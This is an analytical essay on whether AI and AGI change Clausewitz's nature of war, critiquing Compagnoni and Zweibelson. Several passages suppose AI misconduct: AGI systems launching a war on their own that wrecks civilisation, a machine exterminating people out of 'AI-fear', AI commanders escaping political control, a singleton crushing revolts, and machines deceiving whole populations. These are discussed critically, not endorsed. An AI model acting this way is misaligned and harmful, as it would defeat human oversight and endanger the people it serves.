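Layton's other example is Gaza, where Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. He says the Lavender system found foot soldiers more easily than senior commanders, so foot soldiers came to make up most of the target lists. This is a plausible example of software influencing how an army fights, much as COA-GPT's scoring could favour a frontal attack with heavy losses.

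Neither example shows a change in the nature of war. Clausewitz's trinity describes a war as a whole, so the people and tools used in it need not each have all three elements. Armies have used mercenaries, who may feel no hatred, and railway timetables, which have no political aims. If a government still sets the aims and an enemy still resists, adding software to the staff changes how people reach decisions, but everything in Clausewitz's account is still present.

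### Settling a war by arithmetic

Compagnoni agrees that current AI does not change the nature of war, but thinks that AGI, which he describes as AI with human-like capabilities, could do so if it became both superintelligent and conscious. Consciousness matters in his view because war requires intention. He would call violence by a machine without a freely chosen purpose an "unnatural disaster" rather than a war.

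Having aims that guide its actions seems enough for a machine to count as fighting a war. It could pursue a goal, predict resistance and try to overcome it whether or not it had any experiences. Requiring consciousness makes the question needlessly hard, because philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is.

A perfectly rational machine might make war by algebra possible. Suppose two fleets have 60 and 40 equally good ships. In a simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still fighting. The larger fleet would then destroy the smaller one and have

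√(60² − 40²) ≈ 45

ships left. Compagnoni suggests that two machine commanders might agree on the likely outcome and each destroy their own forces to match it. In this case, one side would sink 15 of its ships and the other all 40. He compares the idea to an episode of *Star Trek*.

But if both machines treated the forecast as reliable, the weaker state could hand over the disputed island without a fight, and all 100 ships would survive. The stronger state might want the weaker one to sink some of its ships so that it couldn't retake the island later, but the stronger state would have no reason to sink any of its own. The weaker state would then worry that it might face further demands once disarmed, which is the commitment problem again. Accurate forecasts might therefore prevent some wars but not all, and preventing wars would not change the nature of war.

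Compagnoni also asks whether a superintelligence could remove chance from war. He accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible, because tiny errors in describing a complex system can grow into large ones, but expects AGI to suffer almost no friction compared with people. That may be true against a human opponent. Against an equal, some chance would remain however intelligent both sides were. Suppose one machine can attack either of two equally valuable ports and the other can defend only one. Each should choose at random, because the other could learn any pattern, so about half of the attacks will hit an undefended port.

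Compagnoni is least sure what would happen to passion. A machine might value itself so highly that it saw any human activity as a threat, and he thinks this constant "AI-fear" could lead it to exterminate people. He concludes, to his own surprise, that passion might be the only part of Clausewitz's trinity to survive. But this uses the word very loosely. A machine that destroyed every possible threat because it had calculated that this was safest would have what Clausewitz calls hostile intentions, which can exist without hostile feelings.

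Compagnoni ends by distinguishing human wars, whose nature an AGI might change by taking part, from an "AGI-war" between machines, which would have a nature of its own. He also doubts that superintelligent machines would wage war on people, since people don't wage war on apes or cats. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike apes, can sign treaties and threaten power stations. A machine that had to bargain with people or deceive them would be treating them as opponents.

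### War as a human invention

Zweibelson (2024), in *War Becoming Phantasmal*, holds that war is a social construction, like law or religion, and his argument doesn't depend on how well a machine calculates. Unlike a mountain, a war exists only because people share certain beliefs about what they are doing. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a huge cocktail party in Paris gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz but is still a party and not a war.

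Zweibelson adds that people have already changed their beliefs about war. Many earlier societies thought that gods decided battles, while modern ones put human leaders in charge and look for scientific laws of war. He regards the belief that war has an enduring nature as another product of this modern outlook. If people created war, a mind that surpassed theirs might create something different that they couldn't understand.

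He is right that "war" isn't a natural kind like gold, and this weakens any claim that it must exist for ever. But Clausewitz's account can still be true, because an activity people invented may keep the same basic features for as long as they practise it. Chess is also an invention, and a machine that plays it far better than any person is still playing chess. If the machine stopped following the rules, it would be doing something else, and chess itself would not have changed.

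Zweibelson's own examples suggest the same conclusion about war. He says that ants and bees fight in organised groups but don't wage war, because they can't imagine it. If fighting counts as war only when the fighters have the concept of war, then a conflict between machines that used a wholly different concept wouldn't be war either. But machines that learned about war from human writing, as current language models have, might well share the human concept.

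### Phantasmal war

Zweibelson uses "phantasmal war" to mean a conflict that people can't detect or can't understand while it is happening to them. In his 2024 article, he imagines armed, autonomous spacecraft from rival countries passing behind the Moon, out of contact with Earth. Only debris comes out the other side, and nobody on Earth knows who attacked first. This is not entirely new, since a sea mine can also sink a ship with nobody watching, and governments build and place both kinds of weapon for political reasons.

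In 2026, Zweibelson gave more weight to a different feature, the destruction of a society's shared sense of reality. A machine might combine untraceable cyberattacks, financial crashes and convincing fake videos until people could no longer agree on what was happening. Soldiers would then see no reason to leave their barracks, and armies would lose without fighting.

One of his scenarios shows how this might work. In 2030, as China prepares to invade Taiwan, the island's infrastructure begins to fail, and almost overnight 80 per cent of its citizens stop wanting to resist reunification. Outsiders can find no pattern except that the people who still object tend not to use certain social media, or hardly use computers.

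Most of the methods are old. British propagandists in the Second World War ran a radio station that posed as a German one. The Stuxnet worm showed Iranian engineers normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges, so they too were unaware of the attack. Zweibelson himself draws on the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who held that all war was deception and that the best general won without a battle.

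AI could make propaganda possible on a new scale. 10,000 human propagandists, working 2,000 hours each, would need about a year to hold an hour's conversation with each of 20 million people, and a campaign involving that many propagandists would be unlikely to stay secret. Software with enough computing power could hold all those conversations in one evening and adapt each one to the listener. A difference that large might well have new political effects, since a government would have no time to notice the campaign and respond.

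Whether the campaign would succeed is much less certain. In one of Zweibelson's real examples, a faked call used the American president's voice to tell people not to bother voting in a primary election. Officials could identify the fraud and explain it to voters. People also check what they see on a screen against what they hear from neighbours and see for themselves, so a machine would have to deceive most of them consistently and at the same time.

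Zweibelson also conflates persuading people to surrender with breaking their shared sense of reality. In Taiwan, the attacker wants people to agree to give in. Without a shared sense of reality, they would be unable to agree on anything, including surrender. That might help an attacker who only wants to stop them from resisting, but it would make the country very hard to govern afterwards.

Zweibelson makes the modest and reasonable claim that phantasmal war extends older forms of war and doesn't replace them. The idea of a war that nobody recognises as a war is harder to reconcile with Searle's theory, in which people's beliefs help to make something a war. To reconcile them, Zweibelson would have to say that the attacker's beliefs are enough, or that a machine's beliefs can take the place of human ones.

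### Two machines in 2030

In Zweibelson's 2030 scenario, American and Chinese AGI systems have spent several years curing diseases and making their societies rich when the American system takes over national defence. This sets off a phantasmal war between the two systems. They destroy each other, and within hours almost all advanced technology stops working. Zweibelson writes that this returns humanity to the seventeenth century and that neither side is sure who won.

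The systems in this scenario can't directly harm people, but the consequences would be extremely violent. The world's population has grown from well under a billion in the seventeenth century to more than eight billion now, and a large share of those people would die without modern fertiliser, transport and medicine. Depriving them of these should count as an act of war if cutting off a city's food does.

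The Chinese system attacks because it predicts that it will lose its chance if it waits, which is the familiar logic of preventive war. Unlike in earlier preventive wars, no government chose this one or had time to stop it. This breaks the link Clausewitz drew between war and policy, although the violence and the clash of wills remain.

### The idea of a last war

Zweibelson thinks that military theory needs a new philosophy, which he calls "techno-eschatology", to deal with such dangers. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world. He takes the idea from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who wrote the introduction to a 1968 edition of *On War*. Rapoport contrasted Clausewitz's political view, in which states fight one war after another, with an eschatological view, in which history leads to a final battle that ends war for good. His examples of the eschatological view included religious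 beliefs about Judgement Day and the Marxist belief in a world revolution.

Zweibelson suggests that technology could bring about the last wars, fought during a sudden rise of AGI that he thinks could begin as soon as 2030. Afterwards, people may be extinct, turned into something else, or living under a machine that has removed their reasons to fight.

The 2030 scenario is a poor example of a last war. It leaves the survivors in conditions something like those of the seventeenth century, when Europeans fought the Thirty Years' War. War would end only if the conflict also left nobody able or willing to start another.

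Believing in a last war could also make one more likely. States often keep agreements because they expect to need each other's trust later. Suppose breaking a truce gains a state 3 immediately but costs it 1 in every later crisis, and each crisis has a probability p of leading to another. The expected later cost is p / (1 − p), so breaking the truce pays if

3 > p / (1 − p), or p < 75%

At 90 per cent, the later loss is 9 and the state keeps the truce. If the state thinks this crisis will be the last, the later loss is zero and nothing outweighs the temptation to cheat.

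Zweibelson wants his philosophy to help democracies win the race to AGI and survive it. But his advice depends on better policy being able to change the outcome, which conflicts with the eschatological belief that the final battle is unavoidable. The warning that one AI conflict might do permanent damage is useful, and governments can act on it without believing that history has a fixed ending.

### Four cases

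Asking the same questions about each kind of dominant AI makes the disagreement easier to judge. Is there violence? Does it serve a political purpose? Do two sides resist each other? Does chance affect the result?

| | Violence | Political purpose | Opposed wills | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People advised by a shared platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | War with a new character |
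| Machine commander that serves human policy | Yes | Yes, while leaders can still change or stop the war | Yes | Yes | War, though policy may lose its grip |
| Two machine commanders with aims of their own | Yes | Not a human one | Yes, between the machines | Yes | Machine war, or something else |
| One singleton | Possible | Possible | No rival it can't defeat | Little effect on who rules | No war for supremacy |

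Clausewitz's account of war still holds with a shared platform. People still choose the aims, hate or fear the enemy, and misjudge what it will do. The software may push them towards attrition or give them a false picture, but staff officers and newspapers did the same in earlier wars.

A machine commander that serves human policy would feel no hatred, but the governments and peoples on both sides still could. Political purpose is under more strain. Compagnoni argues that fast, almost frictionless fighting would leave policy with a smaller role once a war had begun, even if programmers had written political limits into the machine. Suppose a cabinet wants to make peace after losing 1,000 soldiers, but needs six hours to meet and agree. At 100 deaths an hour, it would stop the war at about 1,600. At 10,000 an hour, it would stop at about 61,000, and most of the war would have taken place while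 the cabinet was still trying to agree.

If a dominant AI escaped political control, it would be an extreme form of an old problem, since generals have done the same. It would change the nature of war only if leaders could never regain control. Even then, someone who believes war's nature is constant could reply that the conflict had stopped being a war and become an accident.

Two machine commanders with aims of their own would still use violence, resist each other and face uncertainty, but their purpose would not come from any human community. Their conflict could still be political, and therefore a war, if "political" means any struggle over power between organised groups, but it would be something new if the word means the policy of human communities. People caught in the conflict would experience it more like an earthquake than a war, unless they organised against the machines. Their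 resistance would then be a war in the ordinary sense, at least on their side.

A singleton would have no rival able to threaten its rule, so no war could decide who rules. Violence might continue, since the singleton could crush a hopeless revolt or exterminate people who had no means of resisting. Bostrom's definition even allows it to tolerate a small war between two provinces, if it could stop the fighting whenever it chose. War would end completely only if the singleton also prevented those conflicts.

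A democratic world republic would also end wars between states, because no independent rivals would remain. Neither outcome would refute the constancy thesis, because war can end without its nature changing, just as people could stop playing chess without changing its rules.

### How much depends on definitions

The Strategy Bridge's *The Objective Value of Clausewitz* criticizes this debate for often turning into a "semantic slugfest" over words such as "violence" and "politics". Two theorists could agree on every event in a conflict between machines and still disagree about whether to call it a war.

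The word "nature" is equally problematic. Ahmad argues that war's nature is constant but also writes that war "exhibits a different nature and outlook in every instance". Echevarria (2008), in *Dueling Natures*, writes that soldiers long agreed that war's nature never changed, and took it to be violent, chaotic and likely to escalate out of control. That list leaves out political purpose, the element that a machine commander puts most at risk. By that definition, war could stop serving policy without changing its nature.

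Whether an attack is called war can still have practical effects. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of which refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply. An attack that nobody could trace to a government, or that no government had ordered, would raise the same question for insurers and for allies who had promised to defend each other.

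Other parts of the dispute are about facts rather than terminology, such as whether a society could lose a conflict without noticing and whether a government can stop a machine commander in time. A defence ministry could investigate the second question during exercises by ordering a ceasefire at a random moment and measuring how long its machines kept attacking.
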